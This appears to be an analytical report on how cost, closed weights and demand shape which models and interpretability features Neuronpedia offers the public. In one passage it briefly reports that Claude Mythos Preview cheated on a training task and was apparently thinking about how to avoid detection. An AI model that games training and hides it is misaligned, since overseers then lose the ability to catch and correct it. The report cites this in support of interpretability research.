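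Lin nevertheless remained the site's "primary contributor", according to Neuronpedia's January 2025 privacy policy. An engineer who knows every part of a system can add a new kind of page in days, which probably explains much of why the site adopted new research so quickly. But that knowledge is hard to replace if the engineer falls ill or resigns. A successor could learn how the site works from its public code, but would still need the passwords, the supplier accounts and experience of what tends to break.

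More money would reduce this risk only if the grants lasted long enough to hire someone. An organisation with a one-year grant can more easily rent servers than promise an engineer a permanent job, because it can cancel the rental at any time. Several years of general support would therefore do more for the site's reliability than the same amount in grants for particular datasets.

### When a supporter's own work is on display

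Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and also has releases on it. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases and featured nine of them. Three of the nine came from Anthropic, two from its fellowship programme and two from Google DeepMind, so a visitor who starts at the top of the page will mostly see work connected with these two companies.

There is no public evidence that money or other support affected those choices. The featured releases include the site's newest interactive tools and its largest collections of features, which any editor would have reason to promote. OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire also have releases on the site, although they aren't on the list of supporters. Five of the 35 releases come from Chanin alone.

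The site also hosts research that is unflattering to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), its main subject. The list includes Stanford's AxBench, whose full title contains the words "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The operator built a new search tool to display it, so the operator probably isn't trying to protect the reputation of SAEs or of the companies that train them.

Even so, outsiders have little information with which to check for influence. Decode Research could help, at little cost, by publishing the size and purpose of each company's support and briefly explaining how it decides which releases to host first and which to feature. The open licence already offers some protection, since researchers who disagree with the selection can publish the same data on their own site, if they can pay for it.

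## How cost shapes which models and features the public can explore

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models. Thirty-one have at most about 14 billion parameters, and ten have between 20 and 32 billion. The two larger ones are Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. The list includes fewer models at the sizes where GPUs become expensive, as one would expect if cost decided what the public can explore.

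Four explanations other than cost would produce a similar list of models. Perhaps few people have trained features for large models, or companies keep the weights of their best models private. Researchers may ask mostly for smaller models, or the team may not have had time to add more. Cases where cost and one of these explanations predict different results would help distinguish between them.

### What visitors can do with each model

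The table below draws on Neuronpedia's announcements and its pages for individual models, such as *GPT2-Small* and *Gemma-3-27B-IT*. A base model is one that its developer has not yet trained for chat. The last column gives the date of the latest evidence of what visitors could run.

| Model | Layers with SAE or transcoder features | Widths | What visitors could run | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
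| GPT-2 Small | All 12 | 25k to 128k | Live tests | June 2026 |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | Several of 26 | From 16k | Nothing, but a "Request" button | Early 2026 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | 16k to 1 million | Graphs, and steering from graphs | Early 2026 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Several of 48 | From 16k | Nothing | August 2026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | 131k | Nothing | Early 2026 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | Several of 62 | From 16k | Nothing | Early 2026 |
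| Gemma 3 27B, chat | Several of 62 | From 16k | Live tests and graphs | June 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 80 | 65k | Live tests and steering | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | None | Jacobian lens | August 2026 |

Some of these entries may be out of date, and a tool missing from one page may still exist elsewhere on the site. In January 2026, Neuronpedia's page for the *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* still had a notice that live inference was not enabled, two months after the team had announced live inference for it. The page for Gemma 2 2B had no box for live tests, although the site could run that model for graphs. Since November 2025, an Available Resources page on Neuronpedia has listed the models and feature sets ready for live inference.

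The table has three kinds of gap. Some models are missing, others have features for only a few layers, and several have feature pages but nothing to run. Cost affects each kind of gap differently.

### Missing models

The site's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku come from Anthropic's paper, and Lin put them in the graph tool's public menus beside those for Gemma 2 2B. They cover only the prompts that Anthropic's researchers chose. Visitors could not try other prompts even if the site had a larger GPU budget, because the model's weights are not public.

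Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in words, separate the effect of cost from that of closed weights more clearly. Anthropic used them on its own models. In one case, the descriptions indicated that Claude Mythos Preview, which had cheated on a training task, was thinking about how to avoid detection. The public demonstration instead runs on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, for which Anthropic also trained NLAs. Anthropic could therefore afford to apply the method to Claude, and it also paid to make a public version, but it did not release Claude's weights. The strongest current models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all missing from the site because their weights are closed.

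A lack of trained features often limits what the public can explore in open models. Neuronpedia's releases include no SAE for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but visitors can study the model with the Jacobian lens, because a lens needs very little text to fit. The Hugging Face repository *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* has lenses for this model that the repository's creator fitted on 25 prompts of up to 128 tokens each, or at most 3,200 tokens in total. Goodfire collected activations from 3 billion tokens for its SAE on Kimi K2, nearly a million times as many. The difference in cost is smaller, because fitting a lens takes much more computation per token.

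An ordinary laptop is enough to fit a lens for a small model. A developer fitted the *jspace-lenses* lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model overnight on an Apple laptop, using 40 prompts that took about nine minutes each.

Attention heads and neurons require no such fitting because they are parts of the model itself. In July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* page had attention heads but no feature set. The page for Llama 3.3 70B covers attention heads in all 80 layers but SAE features in only one. Models appear on the site early when the tools for them are cheap to make, and SAE features follow later if somebody trains them.

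DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also the best example of serving costs affecting which models the public can explore. When Lin introduced interp-engine, the site's faster software, in August 2026, he wrote that the better performance allowed Neuronpedia to host larger models, and by November the site listed DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But interp-engine also meant the team no longer had to write special code for each model, so we can't separate the effect of saving GPU time from the effect of saving engineering time.

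### Missing layers and widths

Neuronpedia has features for only one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50, because Goodfire trained an SAE for only that layer. It has features for three layers of Gemma 2 27B (10, 22 and 34) because Google trained SAEs for only those three. Neuronpedia added the Gemma features in November 2025, more than a year after Google released the SAEs. The site hosts every layer from both releases, so more disks and GPUs would not have given it more layers to host.

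The developers may have stopped there because of the cost of training, or because their purpose didn't require more. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that steering works best with narrow, sparse SAEs around the middle of the model, while using features to classify text probably favours wide SAEs early or late in it. Goodfire sold steering, so one SAE a little past the middle suited its product.

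The SAEs that Neuronpedia added in spring 2026 are also evidence that hosting costs don't determine how many layers are covered. Lin and Chanin list 14 of them, for models from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, and each covers a single layer near the middle. If hosting costs had set the limit, the smallest models would have more layers covered than the largest. Qwen 3.5 0.8B has 24 layers, and feature pages for all of them at a width of 65,536 would take up about 105 gigabytes and cost an estimated $15 a month at the storage prices assumed earlier. Training the SAEs for those layers would have cost more. Modal, a cloud computing company, donated the computing for this model's only SAE and for another on Qwen 3.5 4B.

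Complete coverage of a large model is expensive to produce. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. At Amazon's list price, storing that much would cost $2.5 million a month. Google presumably pays less on its own machines, but few other organisations could attempt a project of this size. Whether anyone has trained a feature set for a model therefore depends partly on cost, though this cost comes before that of hosting the features in a public database, and someone else pays it.

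Gemma Scope 2 is also the release for which hosting costs clearly matter. Chanin and colleagues announced more than 64 million features on the site in January 2026, while the full release has about 630 million by the earlier estimate, even without its transcoders. Hosting the remaining 566 million would take about 38 terabytes and cost about $5,200 a month for both copies of the data. Labelling them would cost $490,000 at EleutherAI's 2024 estimate for the cheaper of its two labelling models. The release repeats each SAE at two levels of sparsity, so many of the extra features would be near duplicates, and the operator has good reason to leave most of them out.

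The missing SAEs are mainly the wide ones. One SAE with 262,144 features at one place in every layer of the ten Gemma 3 models would add up to 98.6 million features, more than the site's whole collection at that time. Yet Google generally recommends widths of 64k or 256k over 16k in *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, its guide to the release for Gemma 3 4B. Anyone who wants a wide SAE that Neuronpedia doesn't cover has to download it and search for examples themselves.

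The advice for graphs is the reverse. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says wider transcoders allow richer analysis but suggests the 16k versions, because the computation required "can grow very large" for bigger models. This limits everyone who makes graphs, including people with their own GPUs.

### Fewer examples for a larger model

Databases can also provide less thorough documentation for the large-model features they include. Neuronpedia's search for examples of feature activations in Llama 3.3 70B covered only 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. One of its searches for Gemma 2 2B covered 36,864 prompts of the same length, or 4.7 million tokens. If a feature fires once per million tokens on average and its activations are spread evenly, it has a 28% chance of never appearing in the Llama corpus and a 1% chance of never appearing in the Gemma corpus.

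GPU prices can't explain this difference. At the rate assumed earlier, running Llama up to layer 50 takes about 19 minutes of GPU time for the smaller corpus and 71 minutes for the larger one. At Runpod's H100 price, the larger corpus would have cost less than $3 more, plus some extra time for finding and writing the examples. A deadline is a more plausible explanation, since the team released the model "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals", when authors respond to reviewers at a large machine learning conference. Larger models also don't always get the shorter search, since the Gemma 3 27B pages draw on 122 million tokens.

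Some features have examples but no label, including the one on the Llama page above and one from Gemma 2 27B. A search by meaning can't find these features, but visitors can still reach them by number or, where the site offers it, by running a text through the model. Gemma 2 27B's page offered no live search in early 2026, so a researcher would have had to come across such a feature by browsing.

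Goodfire also left out some features because they were harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crimes. It removed about 3.5% of the features from its 70B SAE and 30% from its 8B SAE before offering them to customers, though these figures include features that never fired. Safety researchers could ask for the unfiltered versions.

### Missing actions

A model's size does not reliably predict what visitors can do with it. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B had live tests and graphs in June 2026. The base version's page on Neuronpedia, *Gemma-3-27B*, had only stored features, although both versions have the same number of parameters and need the same GPUs. A Gemma 3 12B page from August had neither live tests nor graphs, although that model is less than half the size.

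Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page had a notice that inference was not enabled and a button to request it. A GPU for this model would cost about $197 a month. The *Gemma-2-9B* page had the same button.

A November 2025 release on Neuronpedia comes close to a controlled comparison of two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Andy Arditi and a collaborator, Chen, had looked for features connected with harmful personas in both models, and Neuronpedia published pages for the same seven layers of each. Visitors could test and steer the Llama model but only read about the Qwen model, although Qwen is slightly smaller and would have cost no more to run.

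These cases are consistent with a budget that pays for a limited number of servers, which the team assigns to the models people want. They rule out the simpler explanation that the site runs whatever is cheap. Lin and Chanin wrote in June 2026 that the site was running more than 20 models live, and they polled readers on which to prioritise and which to add. The request buttons serve the same purpose.

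The budget matters because small costs add up. Suppose the team wanted to keep five of the models without live tests always loaded: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 27B and the base version of Gemma 3 27B. By the earlier method, the cheapest suitable cards would cost

$$\$197 + \$321 + \$321 + \$1{,}015 + \$2{,}029 \approx \$3{,}900 \text{ a month}$$

That is less than the cost of a single B300 for Llama 3.3 70B. The team could also avoid the standing cost by starting these models only when somebody asks for them, for a few cents per request, if visitors accept a wait. So a lack of interest, or of time to set this up, better explains why the smallest models aren't running than the price of the GPUs does.

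### The case of Llama 3.3 70B

Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", even though it was the most expensive model on the site to run. Goodfire had released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B model at the same time. The SAE for the 8B model would have been far cheaper to host, but it isn't among the releases that Neuronpedia listed in November 2026. Demand explains the team's choice of the larger model better than cost does.

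The site took ten months to offer the SAE, despite demand for the model. Cost probably influenced the terms, including how many prompts a request can contain and how long they can be.

Steering became available on 22 November, ten days after the announcement. The model was already loaded for activation tests and the GPUs were paid for, so the delay must have come mostly from programming and testing. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b had live tests at the announcement and was due to get steering a few days later.

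Other delays have mixed causes. Google had published the complete Gemma Scope 2 files by December 2025, but a notice on the site's demonstration of them said that uploads and labels would take until 26 January 2026, later changed to 14 February. Searching for examples on that scale uses a lot of GPU time, and staff also have to start the jobs and check the results. Lin wrote in his 2025 post on open-sourcing the code that his team also needs time "to communicate and verify implementations with the researcher", and more GPUs would not shorten those conversations.

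Visitors to Neuronpedia still can't generate graphs on request for Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody has released transcoders for the model's 80 layers on the site, and generating graphs would require a much larger GPU than steering does. Offering graphs would therefore take both the transcoders and the money for a larger GPU.

### Whether convenience steers research

If researchers choose models because a free site already hosts them, they could neglect the models that Neuronpedia lacks. There are signs of this. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Michael Kenney that borrows a method from biology to count small patterns of connections that recur in attribution graphs. It loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so users can start with the graphs already on the site. Giuseppe Birardi's method for automatically grouping a graph's nodes also relies on Neuronpedia's scores, and he tested it on prompts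 about US state capitals, which are similar to the site's own Dallas example.

A loaded model also attracts further projects. After Llama 3.3 70B was loaded in November 2025, it was used for a demonstration of drifting chatbot personas in January and for one of the first two public NLAs in May. In July it became the largest model with a ready-made Jacobian lens. Anthropic and its fellows did much of that research, and they might have chosen this model anyway because it is widely used.

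The number of feature sets released for a model is a rough measure of how much researchers have worked on it. GPT-2 Small has six sets on its page, Gemma 2 2B had four in early 2026, and Llama 3.3 70B has one. All six sets for GPT-2 Small date from December 2023 to July 2024. Nobody added another set of SAEs after that, although it remained the cheapest well-documented model on the site and live tests were still running two years later. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* lists sets from July 2024 to October 2025. Researchers evidently left a convenient model when a better one came with good features of its own.

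Researchers also choose small models because their own hardware is limited. Zach Goldfine, who was learning the field through a public course, built a tool for repeating published experiments and used it on Anthropic's study of emotion concepts. He tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the tool can run on a MacBook. Caleb DeLeeuw trained NLAs for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory. Both would have had reason to start small even without Neuronpedia. *NNsight and NDIF* lists limited computing resources, the engineering work and a lack of access to models' internals as obstacles to studying large models.

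Contributors' budgets affect Neuronpedia's coverage because people can contribute only what their computing resources can produce. The site accepts NLAs, lenses and SAEs from anyone, and has asked in particular for lenses for larger models. However, Adam Karvonen and Bartosz Cywiński each contributed an SAE for a model with 32 billion parameters, though only for one layer.

Counting papers by model would not show whether hosting influences research, because the site also chooses to host popular models. The June 2026 poll has a similar weakness, because it reached readers of Neuronpedia's blog, who are likely to use the models it already runs. A better test would follow two similar models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has live tools, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which does not. Both have had the same seven layers on the site since the same month. If papers using those features favoured Llama by much more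 than the two models' general popularity would predict, the free tools would be the likely reason.

### Whether small models are enough

Small models are useful for developing methods because experiments finish sooner, mistakes waste little time or money, and a student can repeat the work. The methods often work on larger models too. SAEs were applied to GPT-2 Small and later to Llama 3.3 70B, and the Jacobian lens works on models from about a billion parameters to 284 billion. Sometimes researchers want to study the small model itself. OpenAI trained the Python model hosted on Neuronpedia with most of its connections set to zero so that people could understand its circuits, and a much larger model would defeat that aim.

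Researchers also look for cheaper methods when existing ones are expensive. *ICA Lens*, which was added to the site in November 2026, finds interpretable directions with independent component analysis, an older statistical technique. It recommends trying this before "costly learned dictionaries such as large SAEs". A method like this could widen coverage more than a larger hosting budget would, because it reduces the cost of making features.

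Findings carry over between small and large models less reliably than methods do. Andy Xu trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia's team found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts. They could not get it to show more complex behaviour that Anthropic's researchers had seen in Claude, such as planning a rhyme. It is unclear from the test whether the small model doesn't plan rhymes or its NLA is too weak to describe the plan. Either way, studying planning requires a larger model. The best settings also depend on model size. When the team used the Jacobian lens to swap one concept for another, it was easy to make too strong a change in small models, and the swap worked better when applied to fewer layers.

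Anyone may fill the gaps with a private copy of the site, but that takes money and skill. Coding agents have reduced the need for skill, but they don't lower the price of the GPUs. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building a tool was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt".

### How far the site is from the strongest models

More money could partly close the gap between the models the public can explore and the best open models. Several of the best have between 600 billion and a trillion parameters, two to four times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none of them is on Neuronpedia's list. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also has a larger successor, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, of which it uses only 8 to 16 billion per token, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. With the same compression as the older model, the weights would take up about 303 gigabytes,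 slightly too much for one B300. Two B300s would cost about $11,500 a month, twice the cost of running the older model. This estimate leaves out another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory for short word sequences.

Even then, visitors would have no SAE features to browse until somebody trained them. In December 2024, Goodfire said Llama 3.3 70B was, to its knowledge, the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools. Two years later, it is still the largest model with SAE features on Neuronpedia.
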